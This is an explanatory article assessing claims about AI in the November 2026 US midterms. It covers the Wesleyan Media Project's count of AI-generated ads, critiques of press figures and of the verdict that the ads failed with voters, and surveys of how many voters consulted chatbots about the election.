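# Post-election assessments of AI in the November 2026 US midterms

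## The November 2026 midterms and the count of AI-generated ads

On November 3, 2026, the United States held midterm elections, which fall halfway through a president's four-year term and decide every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state offices. Democrats won both chambers, so President Donald Trump faces a Democratic Congress for his last two years in office. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen Republican House districts changed hands. The Senate gains included Texas, Ohio and Kansas, and Kansas had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1932.

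Artificial intelligence played four roles in the campaign, and evidence about one rarely applies to the others. Campaigns and their allies made ads with generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Voters asked chatbots about the election. AI was also a campaign issue. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Democratic ads turned in the fall toward corruption and data centers, the large computing sites that run AI. Finally, people in the AI industry funded campaigns. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave $25 million of his own money to a Trump-aligned super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

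Most of the figures that circulated after the vote concern ads, which are described with three overlapping terms. An AI-generated ad is a political ad made or altered, wholly or partly, with generative AI. The term covers fully synthetic spots as well as spots where AI supplied some of the footage, such as a shot of a handshake that would once have come from a stock-footage library, an example from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The term deepfake is narrower and means synthetic images, audio or video showing a real person saying or doing something they did not. In the Texas Senate race, for example, the Republican, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which an artificial version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue on God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. AI slop is a pejorative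 for cheap, mass-produced AI content. The term refers to the content's quality, whether or not it deceives anyone.

### The verdicts

Some of the assessments came out before the polls opened. In early October, the political scientists Michael Franz and Travis Ridout, who help direct the count that nearly everyone else relied on, described their findings in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026). Two weeks later, *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026), on the technology site Futurism, made the most dramatic claim about scale.

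The day after the election, VentureBeat, which covers technology for business readers, published Franzen's piece, and Gizmodo published Wright's (2026) *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*, the source of the label that caught on most. Deck's (2026) *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, published by Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, relayed the last available spending figure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, drew three lessons from the campaign. Assessments also appeared in Israel and other countries.

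| Author | Outlet and date (2026) | Conclusion in one line |
|---|---|---|
| Franz and Ridout | Salon, October 6 | The AI ads are "weird," and many carry no notice of AI because state laws differ |
| Wilkins | Futurism, October 19 | AI ads have taken nearly a quarter of midterm ad spending |
| Rogelberg | Fortune, October 21 | AI ads went from almost nothing to a nine-figure expense in one cycle |
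| Franzen | VentureBeat, November 4 | Democrats won a historic victory but no single mandate on AI |
| Wright | Gizmodo, November 4 | This was the first AI slop election, and the slop will stay |
| Deck | Nieman Lab, November 12 | Spending on AI ads was more than 3,000 times that of 2024 |

Every conclusion in the table except Franzen's, which is about the election result, relies on the same set of numbers from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising. How well supported those conclusions are therefore depends a good deal on what the group counted.

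### How the Wesleyan Media Project finds an AI-generated ad

The Wesleyan Media Project published its first count of ads with AI content on May 28, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and called the work a new line of analysis. An ad could get onto the list if it carried a disclaimer that mentioned AI, or if journalists or the ad-tracking firm AdImpact had reported AI content in it. The project's own coders, who watch political ads and record their features, were also meant to identify possible AI ads, but in May they had only just started and were behind on recent ads. By September 4, when the project published *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), coders were flagging ads that looked likely to contain AI, and the team then confirmed them or left them out.

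The researchers use AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent to run each ad on the list. The tally covers broadcast television, digital platforms and connected TV (streaming services and apps on a television set).

The dollar figures cover the cost of airing the ads and exclude production costs, which may be very low with AI. The total also includes all of an ad's airtime spending even if AI was used for only two seconds of background, so it is on the high side in that one respect.

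The count is otherwise too low, as the researchers say each time they publish. No federal rule requires an ad to disclose AI. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 30 states require some kind of disclaimer, and most of the ads on the list have none. When an ad has no disclaimer, someone has to notice the AI. Franz said in May that his team can catch "the obvious deepfakes," such as an ad from the race for governor of Maine in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. The team misses less obvious uses. Erika Franklin Fowler, who directs the project with Franz and Ridout, told the New York Times that without a disclaimer it would be hard to know that some ads used AI at all.

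The list therefore gives only a minimum count, and its sample is skewed. An ad is more likely to be on it if it is flashy, if it ran in a state with a labeling law, or if someone's objection to it made the news. An ad in which a consultant used AI just to improve the lighting will almost never appear. This skew affects any generalization from the list to AI in political advertising as a whole, whether about the tone of the ads or about which party made them.

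### From 33 ads to 289

The group updated its figures during the campaign. Its last count before the vote, dated October 29, was 289 ads and $187 million in spending. The averages in the table below are the spending divided by the number of ads.

| Count published (2026) | Ads | Spending | Average per ad | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | $600,000 | 70% | not given |
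| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | $490,000 | 80% | 83% |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | $620,000 | 81% | 88% |
| October 29 | 289 | $187 million | $650,000 | 82% | about 90% |

The same group had identified less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads for the whole 2024 presidential cycle, which would pay for less than a tenth of one average AI ad in 2026. Deck's "more than 3,000 times" is arithmetically correct ($187 million divided by $50,000 is 3,740), but the 2024 total is so small that finding one more ad from that year could have cut the multiple to a tenth. The researchers also described their systematic AI count as new in May 2026, so it is unclear how hard anyone had looked two years earlier. Ridout's description to Fortune, that spending went from "about zero" to a large number, is safer.

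Some of the growth within 2026 must also come from better searching, since the coders started only after the May count. But better searching can't explain all of it. Of the 33 ads on the May list, 20 had first run since the beginning of April, which points to a real surge in the spring, and campaigns spend most of their money in the fall.

The total for AI advertising rose from $80 million as of September 4 to $137 million through October 11, an increase of about 70 percent over more than five weeks. The publication dates make the rise look faster, because the two figures appeared only nine days apart. Franz and Ridout's article in Salon gave the first on October 6, and the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gave the second on October 15.

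Spending averaged $650,000 per ad but varied widely. One ad that Wilkins describes shows Mike Mazzei, a Republican candidate for governor of Oklahoma, embracing an AI-generated Hillary Clinton while an AI-generated Trump pouts beside them. The group behind it, Make Oklahoma Great Again, had spent a little over $200,000 on television time for it, roughly a third of the average. Other ads must have had several times the average spent on them. From September 4 to October 11, the list grew by 56 ads and about $57 million, or about $1 million per added ad, but that figure overstates spending on the new ads because part of the money went to further showings of ads already on the list.

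### Republican ads and Republican money

Reports on the count often confuse the share of ads with the share of money. In the final pre-election figures, Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups sponsored 82 percent of the ads. Wright gives $169 million for Republicans and their allies, which is 90.4 percent of the $187 million total. Deck wrote that 90 percent "of the ads" came from Republican-affiliated groups, but that was their share of the money. Using the October figures, Wilkins attributed 80 percent of the ads to Republicans and wrongly attributed the remaining 20 percent to Democrats. Greenwood's account of the same count gives 81 percent for Republicans and 12 percent for Democrats, with the rest coming from independent candidates and from groups advertising on issues that were at least nominally nonpartisan.

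Nearly all the money that entered AI advertising between September 4 and the end of October was Republican. Republican spending on AI ads rose from roughly $66 million to $169 million, while spending by all other sponsors rose from roughly $14 million to $18 million. Spending per ad also diverged. On September 4, Democratic sponsors had 11 percent of the AI ads and 14 percent of the money, and they had spent more per ad than Republicans (about $620,000 against $510,000). By the end of October, the Republican average had risen to about $710,000, and the average for all other sponsors had fallen to about $350,000. These dollar figures are estimates from rounded percentages, but the pattern is far too large to be a result of rounding.

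Some of this gap could be an artifact of detection, if Democrats preferred uses of AI that coders can't see. But a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, cited by Greenwood, independently supports a real difference, since more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day. Ridout thinks Republican campaigns had less reason to fear that their own voters would object because Republican leaders, especially Trump, have spoken up for the AI industry. That is plausible, but it is an expert's interpretation that the count doesn't test.

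### What share of all ad spending?

To say whether $187 million is a lot, one needs a total to divide it by, and several were on offer.

A week before the election, AdImpact, the firm whose estimates the Wesleyan researchers use, put ad spending for the cycle at $11.21 billion (Katz, 2026, *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $11.21 Billion*). That figure covered reservations as well as purchases (Greenwood, 2026, *The 2025-2026 Election Cycle Is Officially the Most Expensive*), so it included some airtime that had not yet run. The firm's total on Election Day was $11.87 billion (AdImpact, 2026, *Election Day Insights Center*). The final figure was $12.06 billion, which CNBC published and Political Wire relayed (*Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion*, 2026). It was the first midterm cycle to cost more than a presidential one.

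The AI ads that the Wesleyan group identified account for 1.6 percent of AdImpact's final spending total and 1.7 percent of its total from the week before the election, so the choice among AdImpact's totals hardly matters.

The AI share is larger when measured against the Wesleyan group's own total. On October 29, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reported that ad spending had passed $7 billion, which would make the AI share about 2.7 percent. This total is probably lower than AdImpact's $11 billion because it includes fewer types of races. The group's earlier releases cover contests for Congress and governor, whereas AdImpact also counts about $3 billion for races further down the ballot. The Wesleyan total also allows a comparison over time. In May the group compared $19.7 million in AI ads with a total of just under $2 billion, a share of 1 percent.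 On that basis, the AI share rose to between two and three times its May level in five months.

None of these calculations includes the end of the campaign. On November 24, the newest release listed on the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) page was from October 30, and Deck was still using the $187 million figure nine days after the vote. No final tally could be found. If the October 29 count ran through October 25, as the Senate figures published the same day did, AI spending had grown by $50 million in two weeks. As a rough guess, nine more days at that pace would bring the total to around $220 million, or 1.8 percent of AdImpact's final figure. Campaigns may well have spent faster at the end, but the share is very unlikely to have reached 3 percent.

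### Futurism's "nearly a quarter"

Wilkins arrived at 24 percent, a share more than ten times as large. That matches the figures in the Futurism article, which compares $137 million in AI ads with $565 million in midterm advertising overall.

The $565 million, however, comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's March 5 release, *Groups account for over 60 percent of spending* (2026), and covers January 2025 through March 1, 2026. The $137 million covers spending through October 11. Wilkins therefore divided AI spending from nearly the whole campaign by total spending from before the first big round of primaries. The $565 million also covers only House and Senate races. It excludes the $455 million that sponsors had by then spent on races for governor, although the $137 million includes spending on AI ads in those races, such as the Oklahoma ad that Wilkins uses as an example.

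General election spending quickly made Wilkins's total for the entire midterm campaign obsolete. In the two weeks from September 28 to October 11, Senate candidates and their supporters spent $463 million on ads, more than four-fifths of that total. The $137 million is about 2 percent of the $7 billion total from late October and 1.2 percent of AdImpact's $11.21 billion.

The claim that a quarter of the spending went to AI-generated ads is wrong, even allowing for the undercount. A quarter of the final $12.06 billion is about $3 billion, so the Wesleyan researchers would have to have found only one dollar in sixteen. Their list is surely incomplete, and the true figure might be many times theirs if it included every spot whose editor used an AI tool for something. But Wilkins did not argue for that broader count. The article presents the quarter as a share that follows from the group's own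 data, and it does not.

### Was the election "saturated" with AI?

AI-generated ads were a small part of paid advertising in the midterms. The Texas Senate race alone drew $600 million in ads, more than three times the spending on all the AI ads the Wesleyan group found nationwide. Known AI ads accounted for about 3 percent of the $5.51 billion that Republicans spent on advertising, by AdImpact's estimate, and at most a third of 1 percent of the Democrats' $5.11 billion. AI ads may have made up an even smaller share of the ads viewers saw. Ridout pointed out in October that Republicans were paying more per ad because they relied more heavily on outside groups, so each Republican dollar bought less airtime.

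The word is easier to defend if it refers to how widely AI ads had spread. By mid-October they had run in 34 states and appeared in some of the most closely watched contests. Someone who followed the Texas race, or spent a lot of time online, could easily have felt bombarded, which is Wright's complaint. Some of what that person saw would not be in the Wesleyan figures, which count ad spending and so exclude posts that nobody paid to promote. Wright mentions, for example, that Trump often posts AI-generated images of himself on social media.

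Campaigns' use of AI was most routine behind the scenes. In the consultants' survey, 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier, and nearly half used them several times a day. They used them to draft scripts, cut voiceovers, analyze data and write fundraising emails. The New York Times also found AI-written text on campaign websites. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes the Times reporters as saying that campaigns short of money had "rapidly adopted several AI tools," often without the candidate ever mentioning it in public. A search for disclaimers and odd-looking video will not find AI-written scripts or emails, so the $187 million leaves out most of the AI use that had become routine for campaigns by November 2026.

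## Whether AI-generated ads failed with voters

The Wesleyan figures measure what sponsors spent to run AI-generated ads, not whether the ads changed anyone's vote. Wright addressed that question in Gizmodo the day after the election and concluded that the ads had flopped.

Wright's argument goes roughly like this. Campaigns ran AI ads on a scale never seen before. Republicans and their allies paid for most of them, and Republicans then lost. The ads therefore "clearly didn't resonate" with the electorate, whether their makers wanted to scare people or make them laugh. Wright still expects the ads back in 2028, with better tactics. (Wright also takes the result as a rebuff to the AI industry, which is a separate claim and needs separate evidence.)

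AI-generated ads ran on a new scale, and their main sponsors lost. Those two facts are not enough to show that the ads failed with voters, because an ad can gain or lose votes for a campaign whether the campaign wins or loses. Wright offers three cases as further support.

### Was it the first?

Wright's headline calls 2026 the first AI slop election, though Wright says AI propaganda isn't new. Before the 2024 election, the Republican National Committee released "What if?", an AI-generated ad about a future in which migrants overwhelm the border and crime shuts down San Francisco.

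Many people had expected 2024 to be the AI election. It was the first in which the public had wide access to software that generates images, audio and video, as PolitiFact noted, and sixteen states passed laws about AI in campaigns. In one notorious deception, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them to sit out the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million. But the feared wave of deceptive deepfakes never really arrived, Michigan Public (2024) reported that December. In many countries, the most visible use of AI was for memes and other material not disguised as real, which politicians and their supporters often shared openly.

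That is a fair description of slop, so if the label refers to a kind of content, there is a good case for applying it to 2024. Examples also appeared between the two elections. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) mentions the widely criticized AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani that Andrew Cuomo ran in New York's 2025 mayoral race. The difference in 2026 was how much money sponsors put behind the content. Wright's "first" is defensible if it means the first election in which sponsors bought AI ads in bulk.

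### Three candidates who lost

Wright's cases are Jonathan Lockwood in Oregon, Spencer Pratt in Los Angeles and Michael Lee in North Carolina. Only Lee was on the ballot in November.

On May 11, Lockwood's campaign for Oregon's 5th Congressional District posted an AI-generated ad on Facebook. It shows Governor Tina Kotek and Representative Janelle Bynum, both Democrats, laughing maniacally before a Satanic altar and chasing three blond children. Wright points out that Kotek and Bynum both won reelection in November. But by May 20 Lockwood had already lost the Republican primary to Patti Adair, a county commissioner. Adair had nearly 57 percent of the vote when Baumhardt (2026) reported the result in *Deschutes commissioner wins Republican nod for Oregon's 5th Congressional District*, and led Lockwood 59 percent to 39 three days later (Willamette Week, 2026). Bynum beat Adair in November,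 so her win is no evidence about Lockwood's ad.

The primary isn't much better as evidence. Republican primary voters were choosing between Lockwood and Adair, and the ad attacked two Democrats. It may have put some of those voters off, or it may have gained attention for a law student with little money. A final share of 39 percent is compatible with either.

Pratt, a former reality TV star, ran for mayor of Los Angeles. The video that Wright describes casts him as a Batman-like superhero, with Mayor Karen Bass painted as the Joker, and it had well over five million views by November. Charles Curran, a filmmaker, posted it on May 5, and Pratt, whose campaign didn't make the video, reportedly reposted it. Pratt lost in the primary about a month later. FiftyPlusOne says that fans made many of the AI videos supporting him and that he became prominent partly because of them. If that is right,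 he may have finished higher than he would have without the videos.

FiftyPlusOne speculates that videos like these are meant less for ordinary voters than for online influencers who already like the candidate. The videos could then bring in donations, followers and a national profile without winning many votes from Los Angeles residents, which would be consistent with the candidate losing despite five million views.

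Others in the race tried to benefit from the backlash. One video covered the same complaints as Pratt's campaign, such as homelessness and the handling of the Palisades fire, and ended with the line "No AI was used in the making of this video." Washington Monthly (2026), which described the video in June, thought it reasonable to expect that AI would make average voters suspicious of an ad. It also warned that one mayoral campaign is too little data for sweeping conclusions about whether AI ads work.

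Lee, whom Wright calls an "incumbent Republican senator," sat in the North Carolina Senate, not the US Senate. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senator Michael V. Lee (Rep)* page lists him as majority leader, representing District 7 in New Hanover County. According to Billman (2026), in *Michael Lee's Two-Front War*, he hoped to become leader of the whole chamber. He first had to hold a swing district that Democrats repeatedly target.

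Lee's ad, "Bonkers Bichler," showed his Democratic opponent, yoga studio owner Jessica Bichler, grinning and tied in knots like a pretzel. The ad carried a jokey disclaimer that AI was "definitely used to generate these silly video clips." Smelser (2026) reported in *N.C. Senate candidates Lee, Bichler clash over AI ad* that the two clashed over it at a forum in Wilmington on September 3. Bichler won 53 percent to 47.

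A longer list of losing candidates who used AI ads wouldn't show that the ads failed, though Wright says the examples "go on and on." Republicans sponsored most of the known AI ads and lost heavily that year, so the ads would have appeared mostly in losing campaigns even if they had no effect. Showing that they failed would require comparing candidates who used them with similar candidates who didn't, including the winners in both groups.

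### Lee's defeat and the statewide swing

Lee's race allows a rough version of that comparison. When a party has a bad year, it loses ground in most districts, whatever the local candidates do. Political analysts call this shared change the national swing. The statewide change in North Carolina includes that swing plus anything particular to the state. If Lee had lost much more ground than other Republicans, that would be some reason to suspect that his campaign, and possibly his ad, hurt him.

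Lee's share of the two-party vote fell a little less, by 7.0 points, from 54.4 percent in 2024 to 47.4 percent in 2026. The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *November 05, 2024 General Election Results by Contest* (2024) lists 63,217 votes for Lee, 52,953 for the Democrat David Hill and 4,903 for a Libertarian. Its *November 03, 2026 General Election Results by Contest* (2026) lists 43,718 for Lee and 48,535 for Bichler, with no Libertarian in the race. The shares exclude the Libertarian's votes to make the two years easier to compare.

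The state Court of Appeals races are a good measure of the statewide change because most voters know little about the candidates beyond their party. Each of the two years had three such races between a Republican and a Democrat, and the average Republican share fell from 51.6 percent to 43.1 percent, a drop of about 8.6 points. If Lee's share had fallen by that much, he would have received about 45.9 percent and lost by eight points instead of five.

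The same returns can be used to compare Lee with other Republican state senators. In state Senate Districts 1 to 43, twenty Republican incumbents, including Lee, had beaten a Democrat in 2024 and faced one again in 2026.

| Republican candidates | Share in 2024 | Share in 2026 | Change in points | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Lee, District 7 | 54.4% | 47.4% | −7.0 | Lost |
| Lisa Stone Barnes, District 11 | 51.3% | 47.3% | −4.0 | Lost |
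| Buck Newton, District 4 | 55.1% | 48.8% | −6.3 | Lost |
| Norman Sanderson, District 2 | 57.3% | 53.7% | −3.5 | Won |
| Brad Overcash, District 43 | 61.8% | 50.9% | −10.9 | Won |
| Average of the 19 incumbents other than Lee | 63.3% | 55.5% | −7.8 | 17 won, 2 lost |
| Average of the Court of Appeals candidates | 51.6% | 43.1% | −8.6 | All lost |

(The shares cover only the two main parties, and the changes come from unrounded figures.)

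All 20 lost ground, 13 of them by more than Lee and six by less. Overcash had the largest drop, nearly 11 points, but kept his seat by 1,338 votes because he had started so far ahead. The three who lost their seats had the narrowest wins in 2024, and all three had smaller drops than the group's average. Keeping a seat therefore depended mainly on the size of the 2024 win. Judging the campaigns by who won would place Overcash's above Barnes's, although Barnes held on to far more of her support.

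Republicans in Lee's county also lost contests that had nothing to do with Bichler. *Election 2026* (Schachtman, 2026) reported that Democrats swept the New Hanover school board and county commissioner races. A cartoon of a yoga teacher is unlikely to have caused the school board losses. *Five Takeaways From the 2026 Midterms in North Carolina* (Anderson, 2026) described the result as a "shellacking" for Republicans at every level of government.

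These results do not show that "Bonkers Bichler" helped Lee. The changes among his colleagues ranged from 3.5 to 10.9 points, so a gap of about a point in either direction is well within the ordinary variation between districts. Lee was also the majority leader, in a heavily contested race, and may have had advantages unrelated to the ad. Some of the other 19 may have run AI ads too, which would weaken the comparison.

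The returns also can't rule out that the ad hurt him. Lee finished 2.6 points short of half the vote, so for the ad to have decided the race, it would have had to move about 2,400 voters from him to Bichler. To keep his seat, he would have had to limit his losses to 4.4 points, and only Sanderson and Barnes among the other 19 managed that. Lee may have been on course to join them until the ad went wrong, but it's much more likely that he was going to lose anyway.

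Turnout is lower in midterms, but Lee received 31 percent fewer votes than in 2024, while the Democratic total in his district fell by only 8 percent. Statewide, Republican votes for the Court of Appeals fell by 37 percent and Democratic votes by 11 percent. Election returns don't show whether individual Republicans stayed home or switched sides, but the pattern suggests that many stayed home. An ad can matter by getting supporters to the polls as well as by changing minds, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that most digital campaigning is meant to mobilize supporters. Wright's question of whether an ad "resonated" doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

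### Texas and the deepfakes of James Talarico

Texas looks like a better example for Wright than any of the three in the article. James Talarico was repeatedly targeted with deepfakes and won a Senate seat in a state that usually elects Republicans. NPR also concluded in a late November retrospective on the campaign that AI ads had not swayed voters, and its story included Talarico's victory.

Ken Paxton's ad with the Bible and the crayon was one of several. In June, a Trump-aligned group called Citizens for Sanity announced it would spend six figures on an ad in Texas. According to FiftyPlusOne, the ad shows an AI-generated Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" that praises gender transitions for minors.

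A six-figure sum is less than one six-hundredth of the ad spending on the Texas race. In a campaign of that size, even an ad that worked very well or backfired badly might have no noticeable effect on the result. Talarico won, so deepfakes on this scale were not enough to defeat him, but it is unknown whether his margin would have been larger or smaller without them.

Experts had disagreed beforehand about what such ads would do. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (September 2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, suggested that Paxton might be taking an unnecessary risk because people on the left and the right both distrust AI. She thought he would probably do better to use Talarico's actual words. But Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, noted that an ad's emotional effect can persist even when viewers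 recognize it as synthetic. Both could be right, for different viewers or even for the same one, and an election result shows only the combined effect.

Polls give Kreps only limited support. In a Siena/New York Times survey in May, which FiftyPlusOne cites, 35 percent of registered voters called AI "mostly bad" and 16 percent "mostly good," but the largest group, 45 percent, said neither. Among Republicans, 27 percent said mostly bad and 22 percent mostly good. An ad meant to rouse Republicans would therefore reach an audience with fewer objections to AI than the public at large. People's opinion of a technology is also only indirect evidence of how they react to an attack ad that uses it.

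AI-made media may also do harm that has nothing to do with who wins. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios he worried less about such media duping people than about bad actors dismissing genuine recordings as fakes. Talarico's victory doesn't indicate whether that happened in 2026.

### Four steps of evidence

A framework from outside the United States is useful for sorting these claims. Three weeks before the vote, Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew on the Israeli science site Hayadan, separated four things that reports about AI in elections tend to run together:

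1. The technology is capable of producing the content.
2. Someone is documented to have used AI to produce it.
3. Someone distributed it in a coordinated way.
4. It had a proven effect on how people voted.

Each step needs its own evidence, and Blizovsky thinks that most publicized cases reach only one of the first three. A large audience does not show that a case has reached the fourth step, because people share videos to mock them or out of anger, and even someone who believes a fake may vote as before. Blizovsky was thinking mainly of influence campaigns and deceptive fakes, such as networks of invented social media accounts. Paid political ads are a more open form of organized distribution, but the fourth step is the same for them.

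| Claim | What the evidence supports | What is missing for the fourth step |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads | Documented use and paid distribution | Any measure of viewers' votes |
| Curran's video for Pratt had over five million views | Documented use and wide spread | How many viewers could vote in Los Angeles, and how they would have voted without it |
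| Deepfakes failed to stop Talarico | Documented use and a known result | An estimate of Talarico's margin without them |
| "Bonkers Bichler" backfired on Lee | Documented use, a public dispute and a known result | A comparison of voters who did and didn't see it |
| AI-generated ads as a group didn't work | Documented use, and losses by the main sponsors | A comparison with similar campaigns that didn't use AI |

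Reassuring claims need the same caution that people usually apply to alarming ones, such as the claim that a deepfake swung an election. "The ads did not sway voters" is a claim about the fourth step, and establishing it takes the same sort of study as establishing the opposite. Wright has good evidence for use and scale, but goes from there directly to a conclusion about the fourth step.

There is some case for placing the burden of proof on whoever thinks the ads worked. The Brennan Center notes that recent academic work casts doubt on how well political campaigns persuade people to support a particular candidate. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* similarly argues that voters already receive so many messages during a campaign that one more adds little, and that there is no obvious reason why synthetic content should persuade better than authentic content. It considers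 strong direct effects on voters' preferences unlikely and weak or indirect ones conceivable.

That is the best argument that AI ads changed few votes in 2026, and it would have been just as strong if Republicans had won. Its conclusion differs slightly from Wright's, because it suggests that AI ads were about as ineffective as other ads, while Wright thinks voters turned against AI ads in particular.

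The Reuters Institute makes an exception for places where voters hear little else about the candidates, since AI content could have a stronger effect there. By that reasoning, a state legislative race would be more likely to show an effect than the Texas Senate race, where voters could hardly avoid hearing about both candidates.

### What experiments could add

Blizovsky says that controlled experiments and surveys that follow people over time, among other kinds of study, could reach the fourth step, but that such evidence is still rare. Of these, a randomized experiment gives the clearest evidence. Researchers assign people to groups at random, show the groups different things and then ask how they intend to vote. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, including their reaction to the national mood.

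An experiment on AI ads would need at least three groups: one that sees the AI-generated ad, one that sees an ordinary ad with the same message, and one that sees an unrelated video. Comparing the AI ad with the unrelated video would show whether the ad works, and comparing it with the ordinary ad would show whether using AI makes it work better or worse. Wright's verdict doesn't separate these two questions. "Bonkers Bichler" might have failed because it looked artificial, or because voters in Wilmington didn't mind yoga.

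The best-known experiments so far test disclaimers. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants ran one, described by FiftyPlusOne, in which researchers put AI disclaimers on a mixture of real and fake videos, and viewers trusted the videos with disclaimers less. FiftyPlusOne infers that AI ads might backfire, but because real videos carried the disclaimer too, the experiment measured the effect of the disclaimer rather than the effect of AI content. Blizovsky also cites the Wesleyan finding that 69 percent of the AI ads identified by early September didn't disclose their use of AI. Even when an ad has a disclaimer, viewers may not notice or remember it. In another study, described in Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, as many as 37 percent of participants didn't remember seeing one.

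The inference is stronger for obviously fake ads. Viewers don't need a disclaimer to know that Bichler can't tie herself in a knot, and they might react to the fakery as participants reacted to a label. They might instead just find it funny, and the label experiments don't show which reaction to expect.

Part of the reason for the scarcity of good evidence is arithmetic. Suppose that about half of the people in an experiment would vote for the sponsor's candidate anyway, and that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

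n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect as a proportion. To detect a change of one percentage point (d = 0.01), researchers need about 39,000 people in each group. For a change of 2.6 points, which is what "Bonkers Bichler" would have had to do to cost Lee his seat, they need about 5,800. Asking participants beforehand how they plan to vote can cut these numbers a lot, but small effects remain expensive to find. A study with a few hundred people in each group that found "no effect" would have missed most effects of a realistic size.

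An experiment of this kind also measures how people respond to an ad they pay attention to, usually once and shortly before answering questions about it. Real voters see ads repeatedly, ignore many of them and have weeks to forget the rest. A campaign could measure an ad's effect under more realistic conditions by randomly choosing which areas see it and comparing the official results afterward. It would need a large number of areas, for the same reason that a survey experiment needs a large number of people, and it would have to withhold the ad from some voters it wants to reach.

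### Will better ads return in 2028?

Wright predicts that Republicans will keep using AI ads and improve them, and that the 2026 versions may come to look as crude as the early AI videos of Will Smith eating spaghetti. The prediction that the videos will improve seems safe. Whether better videos would be more effective with voters depends on why the 2026 ads failed, if they did, and Wright gives two explanations that suggest different answers.

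Better software and more practice should help if the ads failed because they were clumsy. But Wright also suggests that they failed because voters reject AI. In that case, polish would help only if viewers didn't realize an ad was made with AI. Campaigns would then have a reason to hide their use of AI, and researchers would have the most trouble counting the ads most likely to succeed in 2028.

Winning campaigns may have run hundreds of ads with inconspicuous uses of AI, such as an unremarkable crowd scene, because the Wesleyan list misses most of these. The examples that Wright and others cite as failures are nearly all caricatures that are obviously AI-generated. The results could therefore at most count against that style of ad, and they provide very little evidence about using AI to make ordinary ads.

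Campaigns also have reasons to keep using AI ads even if the ads aren't especially persuasive. The Brennan Center expects cheap, easy-to-use AI tools to help campaigns with small budgets compete with richer ones and to make it easier to tailor messages to particular audiences. If an AI ad persuades as well as a conventional one and costs much less to make, a campaign with little money has a strong reason to use it. The saving matters less to the sponsors of the biggest ads, because they spend most of their money on airtime.

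In a survey by the consultants' trade association that FiftyPlusOne reported in June, only 15 percent said that generating creative content had been a valuable use of AI. By the fall, spending on AI ads had grown several times over. The consultants may have changed their minds, or the sponsors who bought most of the ads may never have shared their doubts.

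## What researchers concluded about chatbots and election information

Counts of campaign ads don't cover voters' use of chatbots, where the voter picks the question and perhaps nobody else sees the answer. Researchers discussed this use of AI at Georgetown University a few days before the vote, at a meeting organized by New York University's Center for Social Media, AI and Politics and the Knight-Georgetown Institute. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), published on November 19, gives three takeaways from the meeting. One is that election officials need more resources and coordination to deal with AI, and another is that AI can give voters accurate information but often doesn't. The third concerns the use of AI to measure public opinion.

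### How many voters asked a chatbot?

Bode and Groome cite a survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center in which 8 percent of US adults said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18 (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

Other surveys seem to show far more use. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers politics in general, and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports what registered voters told the pollster Change Research about their plans. Pew also asked about news and about AI-written summaries in search results. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) gives the results on news, and Eddy's *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (2026) gives those on summaries.

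| Survey (2026) | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, March | Ever using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | up to 44% |
| Change Research, May | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Pew, August | Getting news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| Pew, August | Getting news from chatbots, even if rarely | 35% |
| Pew, August | Seeing AI summaries in search results at least sometimes | 77% |
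| Pew, October | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |

These results are compatible. Someone who once asked a chatbot what a filibuster is would count in the first row but not the last. Change Research asked registered voters about their intentions, while Pew asked all adults what they were doing. Pew also finished its October survey 16 days before the election, too early to count people who looked up their polling place the night before, so the final share was probably above 8 percent.

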